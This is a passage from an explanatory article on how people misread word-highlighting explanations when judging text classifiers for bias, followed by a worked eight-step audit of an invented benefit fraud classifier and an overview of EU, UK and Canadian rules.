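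Color did have by far the largest effect. But words of the same color still got different ratings, depending on other features:

- Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may occur because a longer word fills a larger colored box.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings, as did words in sentences where many other words were darker.
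- Ratings crept up over the course of the session.

A word's meaning probably affected its rating because people mixed their own view of its importance with its importance to the model's decision. One participant gave a red period only a 3, saying they were unsure why it would be important. In a bias audit, people could likewise underrate a highlighted "Muslim" if they consider religion irrelevant to fraud, or overrate it if they expect prejudice.

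The team repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and order again affected the ratings, as did capital letters. A word with a capital first letter had about 1.5 times the odds of a higher rating compared with a lowercase word of the same color. German capitalizes all nouns, so part of this difference may arise because the words are nouns. If the capital itself is responsible, an auditor will tend to see "Muslim" as more important than "gay" when both have the same score.

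In a follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. Random scores were shown to 64 people and SHAP scores to the other 36. The effects of word length, order and capital letters appeared again, and the color of neighboring words also mattered. In the group with random scores, a darker "New" could make "York" look more important, because the two words form a familiar phrase. When neighboring words did not form such a phrase, a darker neighbor made the rated word look less important. If a classifier relies heavily on "illegal" in the phrase "illegal immigrant", a reader may therefore also overrate "immigrant".

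The neighbor effects are harder to predict than the effect of length. In the group with SHAP scores, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right, which could raise or lower the rating depending on the rated word's own color. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other.

### Bar charts and corrected colors

Schuff and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce these distortions, this time with real scores from integrated gradients. Each of 60 participants rated words in 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with adjusted highlights and 50 with a bar chart. To adjust the highlights, the researchers used the first study's results to darken words that people tend to underrate and lighten those they tend to overrate.

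The bar chart removed the effect of word length, since a bar is equally wide for every word. The adjusted colors removed the upward drift over the session but created a new distortion related to word length. Neither format corrected most of the other effects. People still judged a word by comparing it with the rest of its sentence, even though the bars had a fixed top and bottom.

A bar chart is therefore a modest improvement, at least for nonspecialists like these participants. The studies tested only whether people read the scores correctly, and someone who does can still draw the wrong conclusion about bias.

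### Spotting racial bias in comments

Wang and colleagues, whose automatic tests favored unsigned scores, also asked six annotators to review 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. The annotators first judged whether a comment was toxic, then saw three signed or three unsigned explanations of the model's prediction. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. Wang and colleagues compared the bias ratings with the measured individual unfairness.

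| Method | Type of highlight | Correlation with unfairness | Interpretability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | unsigned | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | unsigned | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | signed | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | signed | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | unsigned | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, mean | signed | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two occlusion rows, where people spotted bias somewhat better with unsigned highlights than with signed ones. Four of the six annotators also said the unsigned highlights helped them more, and found them less noisy and easier to work with.

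The advantage could be due to chance. With 48 comments, the margin of error around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, which includes 0.34. Among explanations that annotators rated at least 3 for interpretability, the order reversed, with 0.40 for signed occlusion and 0.29 for unsigned. The study also had no condition without highlights, so it cannot show how much annotators would have noticed from the comment and prediction alone.

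Annotators found the highlights from the L2 norm of input times gradient the easiest to interpret, but the bias ratings they gave using them had little relation to the measured unfairness. This suggests that people's preference for a method is a poor reason to choose it. The same type of score did much better in the automatic tests, perhaps because the annotators were reacting to the whole pattern of highlights and not just to the race term.

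### Identical predictions, different verdicts

The clearest evidence that highlights can mislead people about fairness comes from Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies, taken from the Bias in Bios collection, described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from a model, and each correct answer earned a small bonus. One third of the participants saw no highlights. The others saw LIME highlights from one of two logistic regressions:

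- One model used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".
- The other used only words that predict gender. These included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering".

The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed. Both models were right about eight people and wrong about six, and all six errors followed a stereotype. The models labeled three of the four female professors as teachers and three of the four male teachers as professors, but they labeled all three male professors and all three female teachers correctly. Anyone who accepted every recommendation from either model would therefore have treated men and women very unequally.

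| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness of the model (1–5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gender gap in professors labeled as teachers | 19.3 points | larger | 9.7 points |

Perceived fairness differed by more than one standard deviation, although the recommendations were identical. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted came close to judging a biased model fair because those words looked sensible. Their decisions were also more unequal than those of people who saw no highlights. They corrected fewer of the model's mistakes about men, so more male teachers were classified as professors.

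The participants rated the model's procedures rather than its results, and someone can reasonably consider a procedure fairer if it ignores "she". But it would be wrong to infer that such a model treats women equally. Explanations may also reassure people whatever they contain. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no information about a system produced about as much trust as real explanations did.

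Gendered highlights had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study. In both groups, people who considered the model unfair overrode it more. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest.

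These extra overrides did not make the decisions more accurate. When participants saw gendered words highlighted in a woman's biography labeled "teacher", they were more likely to change the label, whether or not she was a teacher. The gender gap among professors fell by half compared with no highlights, which would count as an improvement on a fairness measure. But the gap shrank partly because fewer female professors were mislabeled and partly because more male professors were.

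This second group made a version of the opposite error, which is to object to a prediction because of an identity term that did not affect it. The label on the female teacher was correct, and a model with no gendered words gave her the same one. But the highlights accurately showed that the model they came from relied on gender, so the participants had good reason to distrust it in general. A cleaner test would highlight an identity term that researchers can swap without changing the output, and check whether people still object.

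### When the sensible-looking word is a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared an openly sensitive feature with a proxy. The experiment used tabular data (columns such as loan size and occupation), so it is only indirect evidence about highlighted words. The 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with predictions from a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which could be a women's college.

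Participants judged ten applicants, five of each gender. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. After the first ten applicants, everyone learned that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. US rules treat a rate below 80% of the men's as evidence of discrimination. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were linked to women. Then everyone judged ten more applicants.

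The table shows how the chart and the disclosures affected both whether participants considered the model unfair and how often they themselves accepted women relative to men.

| Comparison | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Chart against no chart | more saw unfairness; women's relative rate fell | no change in perceived unfairness; women's relative rate fell |
| Disclosures, without the chart | no significant change | more saw unfairness if told about the colleges; no change in decisions |
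| Disclosures, with the chart | no significant change in either | more saw unfairness; women's relative rate rose |
| Chart and disclosures against neither | more saw unfairness; no change in decisions | more saw unfairness; no change in decisions |

The chart revealed the bias when a bar was labeled "gender" but not when it was labeled with the name of a college. Some participants even adopted the college, a proxy for gender, as their own reason. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. An auditor who sees "informed" or "bus" highlighted in a case note has even less information for judging bias.

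The disclosures helped people who could see the chart. Practice may explain some of the change, since everyone judged the second ten applicants after the first. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because people without the chart received the same disclosures and did not change their decisions significantly. For a text classifier, the equivalent would be to print next to "mosque" how much more often the word occurs in letters by Muslims, and to report the group error gap alongside the highlights.

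However, people with all the information decided no more fairly than those with none (last row of the table), because the disclosures mostly just undid the harm the chart had caused. Goyal and colleagues recommend the combination for helping people notice bias through a proxy, but not for making their decisions fairer.

The two experiments seem to conflict, because gendered highlights led people to resist the model in one, while a chart that included gender led them to follow it in the other. This is possibly because the highlights in the biographies showed only gendered words, while the loan chart also showed features like the loan amount, which gave people another reason to accept a prediction. One participant agreed that an applicant would pay late because the negatives "aside from gender" still pointed that way. Real text classifiers usually highlight a mixture of words, so auditors may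 face something closer to the loan chart. The experiments also measured fairness differently, since Schoeffer and colleagues compared error rates and Goyal and colleagues compared acceptance rates.

Other research gives little reason to expect that highlights alone will improve people's decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) concludes that experiments have generally not shown that explanations help people follow a model when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that explanations can still make people more confident in their decisions and make a system seem more useful to them.

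### Words that look wrong but are good evidence

People can also fault a model because they misunderstand why a word is informative. For example, "problems" can predict a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested how people interpret such words. Without help, participants correctly judged whether a word pointed to positive or negative sentiment 50% of the time, no better than chance. In only 25% of answers, participants also recognized that the model should treat the word as strong evidence.

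The scores were low partly because the researchers deliberately chose words that seemed unintuitive. Most of the interfaces they tested improved the answers, but no single type of help improved every kind of answer. Showing examples made people better at recognizing that the word was strong evidence, but did not significantly improve their judgments of its direction. Showing patterns improved their judgments of direction, but did not significantly improve their recognition of strength. Both made people more likely to think of valid situations in which the word would make sense.

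For a word like "pregnant" or "Muslim", however, an example can make the association understandable without making it acceptable. The reader also needs to know how the model's use of the word affects people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people stopped objecting to a sensitive feature after learning that it made a model more accurate or its error rates more equal. That information can keep people from condemning a model unfairly, but only if someone has measured the error rates. Otherwise, telling people that the word is useful could persuade them to clear a biased model. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers measurements of individual or group fairness directly, instead of expecting them to infer fairness from the highlighted words.

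## Steps for auditing a public-sector text classifier

An audit office or outside researcher can check a public body's text classifier for bias in eight steps, illustrated here with an invented housing benefit agency and made-up figures. The agency receives 50,000 letters a year in which claimants explain their circumstances, and 15% come from people born abroad. A vendor's classifier, a fine-tuned transformer, gives each letter a probability of being "suspect". If the probability is 0.5 or higher, the agency suspends payment until an investigator has reviewed the claim, which takes five weeks on average. An advice charity complains that the agency suspends migrants' payments too often.

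### 1. Define the decision, the people affected and the access

The auditor first establishes how the classifier's output affects people. Here an honest claimant can lose five weeks of income, so the most important measure is the gap in false positive rates between claimants born abroad and others. In a system that offers people extra help, false negatives would matter more. In one like Signalen, the harm is mostly a delayed response.

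The auditor and the agency should also agree in advance on how large a gap requires action, because once they have the results, both have a reason to argue for a convenient threshold. In the example, they settle on 5 percentage points.

The auditors' access to the model determines which methods they can use. The vendor keeps the model secret but lets them submit about 100 letters per second and receive probabilities, which is enough for occlusion, LIME and counterfactual swaps. A system that returned only "suspect" or "not suspect" would be much harder to audit, because deleting a single word seldom changes the label, so most occlusion scores would be zero.

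Two checks at this stage can prevent wasted work. The auditor can submit 100 old letters and compare the outputs with the agency's logs to see whether the test system is the version in daily use. The auditor can also ask what the classifier receives besides the letter text. If it uses a claimant's age or payment history, the auditor has to submit the same values with every altered letter, and word scores will explain only part of the decision.

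### 2. Draw the letters and find out who wrote them

The audit needs two samples. The first is 6,000 letters, half from each group, which the auditors use to search for influential words. They don't need to know which of these claims were fraudulent. The second is for measuring false positive rates, so someone must have established which of its claimants were honest.

The size of the second sample depends on the gap the auditors want to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number of honest letters needed from each is roughly

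n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

| False positive rates | Honest letters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
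| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,830 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |

About 4% of the agency's letters come from fraudulent claims, so the auditors draw 720 letters per group to get roughly 690 honest ones. They sample the groups separately because a simple random sample would need about 4,800 letters to include 720 from people born abroad. They take only one letter per person, since two letters by the same claimant tend to get similar outputs and so provide less information than two independent ones. All the letters date from after the vendor trained the model.

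The agency already records country of birth. Religion and ethnic origin are more difficult, because they belong to the special categories of data that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects most strictly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under these conditions among others:

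- No other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job.
- The data are pseudonymized and secure, and only authorized people have access.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

Because this provision bans passing the data on, an agency that relies on it apparently can't give outside researchers a list of claimants' religions. The agency would have to run their analysis itself and return only the totals. A national audit office may have separate legal powers to see the data.

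Guessing group membership from names or writing style also makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have actual false positive rates of 15% and 10%, and the guess is wrong for 20% of each group. The measured rates are then 14% and 11%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and detecting it takes about 1,900 honest letters per group instead of 680.

### 3. Score the words with two kinds of method

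The auditors have access only to the model's outputs, so they choose occlusion and LIME. Occlusion did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison with measured unfairness, and LIME did well in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words. The two methods also have different weaknesses. Occlusion can miss a word when another word in the same letter has the same effect, while LIME relies on the model's outputs for badly broken text. If the vendor had shared the model, the L2 norm of the gradient would have been a useful third method.

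At an average of 150 words per letter, occlusion takes 151 runs per letter, or about 900,000 runs for the 6,000 letters. These take two and a half hours at the vendor's speed. LIME with 3,000 copies per letter takes 18 million runs, or just over two days.

The auditors then check how stable the scores are. They run LIME again with different random deletions, and 51 of the 60 highest-ranked words stay the same. They run it once more with a different setting for how fast a copy's weight falls as it loses words, and drop any word whose score changes sign. Many claimants begin with a sentence about where they come from, so the auditors also move the first sentence to the end in 200 letters and score them again to check whether a method favors early words.

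### 4. Build the ranked word list

The auditors build the list from one half of the 6,000 letters and save the other half for testing. They average each word's scores over the letters that contain it and count how many of these letters come from each group. They also combine different spellings of the same word, because people who are still learning the language may write "interpretor" or "intepreter", and counting these as separate words would understate the word's influence.

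A word enters the list if either method ranks it high. These are five of the 60 entries:

| Word | Letters by people born abroad | Letters by others | Occlusion | LIME | Effect on group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sublet | 1% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.0 points |
| cash | 9% | 8% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.2 points |
| interpreter | 12% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.8 points |
| cousin | 6% | 2% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.3 points |
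| Somalia | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.3 points |

The last column is the larger of the two scores multiplied by the difference in frequency. "Interpreter" ranks third by occlusion but contributes far more than the other words to the difference between the groups. The auditors don't know which of these claimants were honest, but about 96% were, so this hardly affects the figures.

They also report the scores of a fixed set of identity terms, such as "Muslim", "Roma" and "refugee", even when those scores are low. Only four of the letters contain "Roma", which is too few to conclude anything from its score.

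### 5. Have people who know the work sort the words

The auditors next ask two benefit caseworkers and an adviser from the charity to judge which of the 60 words the classifier may properly use. Each person works alone, sorting the words into relevant, irrelevant and uncertain. For each word, they read ten excerpts that show it with 20 words on either side, and half of the excerpts come from letters that the classifier flagged. They don't see scores or highlighting, because these could sway their judgment. At 20 seconds per excerpt, the task takes each person a little over three hours.

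They answer the same question each time: could an investigator properly give this word, as the writer uses it here, as a reason for opening a case? If they asked only whether the word predicts fraud, they would accept any correlation in the training data. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a literature review, makes a similar distinction. An agency that names "age" and "employment history" as the main features behind a refusal has described the model's statistical associations, but has not shown that they are legitimate, non-discriminatory and proportionate.

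The three agree that "sublet" is relevant, since tenants who sublet may be hiding income. "Cash" is relevant in "he pays me cash in hand" but not in "the cash machine was broken", so the auditors split it into two entries. All three call "interpreter" irrelevant. They disagree about "cousin", which could be relevant because the benefit can depend on who lives in the household. They also disagree about "Somalia". The agency's rules stop payment after four weeks abroad, regardless of the country.

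Any word they disagree about counts as uncertain. They classify 22 words as relevant, 25 as irrelevant and 13 as uncertain, and the auditors test the 38 irrelevant and uncertain words. The auditors keep the relevant words on file, because a word that is a proper ground for suspicion can still produce more false positives in one group.

### 6. Test the suspect words by swapping and deleting them

In the second half of the letters, 188 mention an interpreter, usually in a sentence like "An interpreter helped me write this letter." The auditors replace the word with others that fit the sentence, delete the whole sentence and, as a control, make a harmless change elsewhere.

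| Version | Letters the classifier flags |
|---|---|
| Original | 52 |
| "interpreter" becomes "adviser" | 24 |
| "interpreter" becomes "neighbor" | 26 |
| Whole sentence deleted | 23 |
| Control: "letter" becomes "note" | 51 |

Replacing "interpreter" with "adviser" clears 29 letters and causes the classifier to flag one it had passed. If the swap merely disturbed the text, about as many letters should change in each direction, and the control should have changed more letters than it did. Deleting the sentence has almost the same effect as either swap, so the mention of an interpreter causes the change, rather than something about the substitutes. "Interpreter" therefore remains a suspect word after the test.

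It is also a plausible proxy for being born abroad and not yet fluent. According to the same 2026 review, the city of Rotterdam used a welfare fraud algorithm with a similar problem, as it treated weak Dutch language skills as a sign of risk.

"Somalia" needs a different test, in which the auditors replace it with "Spain" in the 31 letters that contain it. They have good reason to take the word seriously, because the same review describes how the Dutch tax authority used nationality as a fraud indicator for childcare benefits and wrongly flagged over 30,000 families. The classifier flags the same 14 letters with either word.

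The high LIME score has an innocent explanation. These are the outputs for one letter about a six-week visit to the writer's mother:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither "flight" nor "Somalia" | 0.20 |
| "flight" only | 0.60 |
| "Somalia" only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.60 |

Either "Somalia" or "flight" is enough to indicate a trip abroad, so deleting "Somalia" from the full letter changes nothing, while LIME, with equal weights, gives each word 0.20. The overlap could also hide a real bias. Replacing "Somalia" with "Spain" may have no effect as long as "flight" keeps the output at 0.60, even if the classifier treats the two countries differently. The auditors therefore delete "flight" and similar words from all 31 letters and repeat the swap. The classifier now flags the same 13 letters with either country.

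Even if a swap changes none of the decisions in a sample of 31 letters, it could still change up to about 9% of decisions on such letters in general. To get a better estimate, the auditors take all 240 letters that mention a trip to any foreign country and insert first "Somalia" and then "Spain". The classifier flags 65 letters with "Somalia" and 64 with "Spain", but only 30 when the auditors insert a town in the agency's own country.

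So the classifier reacts to foreign travel, which can be a legitimate reason for review, and not to Somalia in particular. The auditors remove "Somalia" from the list of suspect words and add trips abroad to the list of relevant features that may affect the groups differently. If they had replaced "Somalia" only with a local town, they would have seen a large effect and reported a bias against Somalis that the classifier doesn't have.

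### 7. Measure the error gap between groups

Investigators then review all 1,440 claims in the second sample without knowing which ones the classifier flagged, because that knowledge could influence their verdicts.

| | Born abroad | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 720 | 720 |
| Fraudulent | 32 | 28 |
| Honest | 688 | 692 |
| Honest but flagged | 106 | 69 |
| False positive rate | 15.4% | 10.0% |

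The gap is 5.4 percentage points, which is above the agreed limit of 5, but the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true gap could be as small as 2 or as large as 9. If it is 5.4, the agency suspends payments to about 390 more honest claimants born abroad each year than it would if their false positive rate were 10%, assuming one letter per claimant.

To find out how much of the gap is due to "interpreter", the auditors replace the word with "adviser" in every sampled letter and rerun the classifier. The number of honest letters flagged falls from 106 to 94 among people born abroad and stays at 69 among others, so the gap shrinks to 3.7 points. Changing foreign trips to domestic ones as well reduces it to 3.1 points. More than half of the original gap must therefore come from something else, perhaps from many words with small effects or from the way people write in a second language,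 and an audit that stopped at the word list would have missed it.

The sample contains too few fraudulent letters to compare false negative rates precisely. With about 30 such letters per group and a false negative rate near 30%, the margin of error for the gap between groups is 23 percentage points. Adding known fraud cases from the archive would help, but they include only the fraud that the agency caught.

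An agency that can't afford 1,440 blind reviews can estimate the false positive rate from the flagged claims it already investigates. Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 1,000 letters, and investigators find that 90 of those claimants are honest. If the other 880 claimants are all honest too, the false positive rate is 90/970, or 9.3%. If 20 of them are fraudulent, it is 90/950, or 9.5%. When fraud is rare, the unreviewed letters hardly affect the result. This method can't estimate the false negative rate, which would be zero in the first case and 40% in the second. The false positive estimate also depends on investigators who know that the classifier flagged a claim and may find it harder to clear some groups than others.

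### 8. Record, remedy and repeat

The auditors' file should let someone else rerun the whole test. It contains the model version, the threshold, the random settings, every swap and its result, the source of the group data, and the words the auditors cleared and why. The 2026 review recommends that agencies keep this kind of evidence so that oversight bodies can query and replay it, and that they track changes to thresholds as well as to models. It also argues that developers have to plan for this from the start, because an agency can't reconstruct outputs it didn't store.

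The quickest remedy is for the agency to keep paying claimants until an investigator has reviewed the file, which requires no change to the model. A false positive then does much less harm to an honest claimant, whatever caused it. The agency can also reopen cases in which the classifier flagged a letter that mentions an interpreter.

The vendor then retrains the classifier with copies of letters in which "interpreter" and "adviser" are swapped. Swapping the two words now changes three decisions instead of 30, but "translated" has risen into the top 20. The auditors therefore have to repeat the work from step 3 rather than recheck only the words they flagged before. They run the old and new models on the same 1,440 letters, since comparing different samples could easily miss an improvement of 1 or 2 points. They keep these letters from the vendor, who might otherwise train on them, and draw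 new ones the following year.

A new threshold or application form is also a reason to repeat the audit, even if the model stays the same. If a new form includes the question "Did anyone help you write this letter?", thousands more applicants could use the word "interpreter" in their letters.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The invented classifier would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give almost the same example of a system that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation and then passes them to a human case handler. The human's role doesn't exempt the system, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The draft excludes tax remission from this category on the ground that it is not a benefit or service as such, so a similar classifier for tax relief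 claims might not be subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

*Article 10*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases. An agency could examine this data thoroughly without measuring how individual words affect the classifier's decisions. The amendments also clarify that organizations that only use a system may process sensitive data to look for bias, but that provision doesn't require them to.

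The European Union postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. An agency whose system is already in service before the first date has until August 2, 2030, unless someone significantly changes the system's design. The text does not make clear whether routine retraining counts as such a change. If it does, the deadline for many classifiers could come almost three years earlier.

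Technical standards are late too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the act's harmonized standards, on quality management. The others were still in development, so an auditor can't yet cite a complete set of official tests.

People affected by a decision also have a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organization that used a high-risk system has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention words, features or scores, so an agency might satisfy it by telling a claimant that software had selected the letter for review and that an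 investigator had then found undeclared rent.

The agency's claimants probably can't use this right today. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, the right is also likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

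The amended act may help investigators more than claimants. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authority supervising AI systems for documents that exist under the act, and that authority must request them from the developer or the agency if necessary. An equality body could get the results of a vendor's own bias tests this way, if the vendor has documented any.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

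In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty prescribes no technical test, but an authority can't simply rely on its supplier. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force had never checked, either itself or through an independent party, whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning would apply to a benefit agency whose vendor keeps its model secret. The agency could check for bias with a counterfactual swap, which needs only the model's outputs.

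The UK also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for government bodies to publish what their algorithms do. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) describe the UK's approach as mandatory administrative guidelines. They found that very few public registers of algorithms anywhere disclose enough to evaluate a system. The Dutch entries for Signalen do not disclose enough either.

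Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact and test it for unintended bias before launch, and to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. Like the EU and UK rules, it doesn't require agencies to calculate attribution scores or otherwise show how individual words affected a decision, so auditors who want that evidence usually have to produce it themselves.

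### Guidance for government auditors

Supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that examine how governments spend money and follow the law, have written guidance for such audits. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's audit office, that office and its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing machine learning in public administration. They based it on pilot audits, earlier audits of ordinary software and research findings.

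The white paper contains a catalog of audit topics, chosen by risk, with methods for testing each one. According to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the white paper also comes with a spreadsheet to guide auditors, who need some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning. Auditors with that level of skill can carry out the eight steps above except step 3, for which an audit office may need a data scientist. The white paper is guidance for auditors, so it can't require an agency to supply word scores.

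Demand for such audits has grown unevenly. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* recounts that the Dutch audit office developed its own framework as public debate intensified, especially after a court in The Hague ruled that the fraud detection system SyRI breached European law. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* reported that the office's auditors were not finding many cases of machine learning in public decisions, though they expected more. Auditors who see few cases will seldom have a word list or a set of tested swaps from an earlier audit to reuse, which is another reason to publish them when an audit ends.
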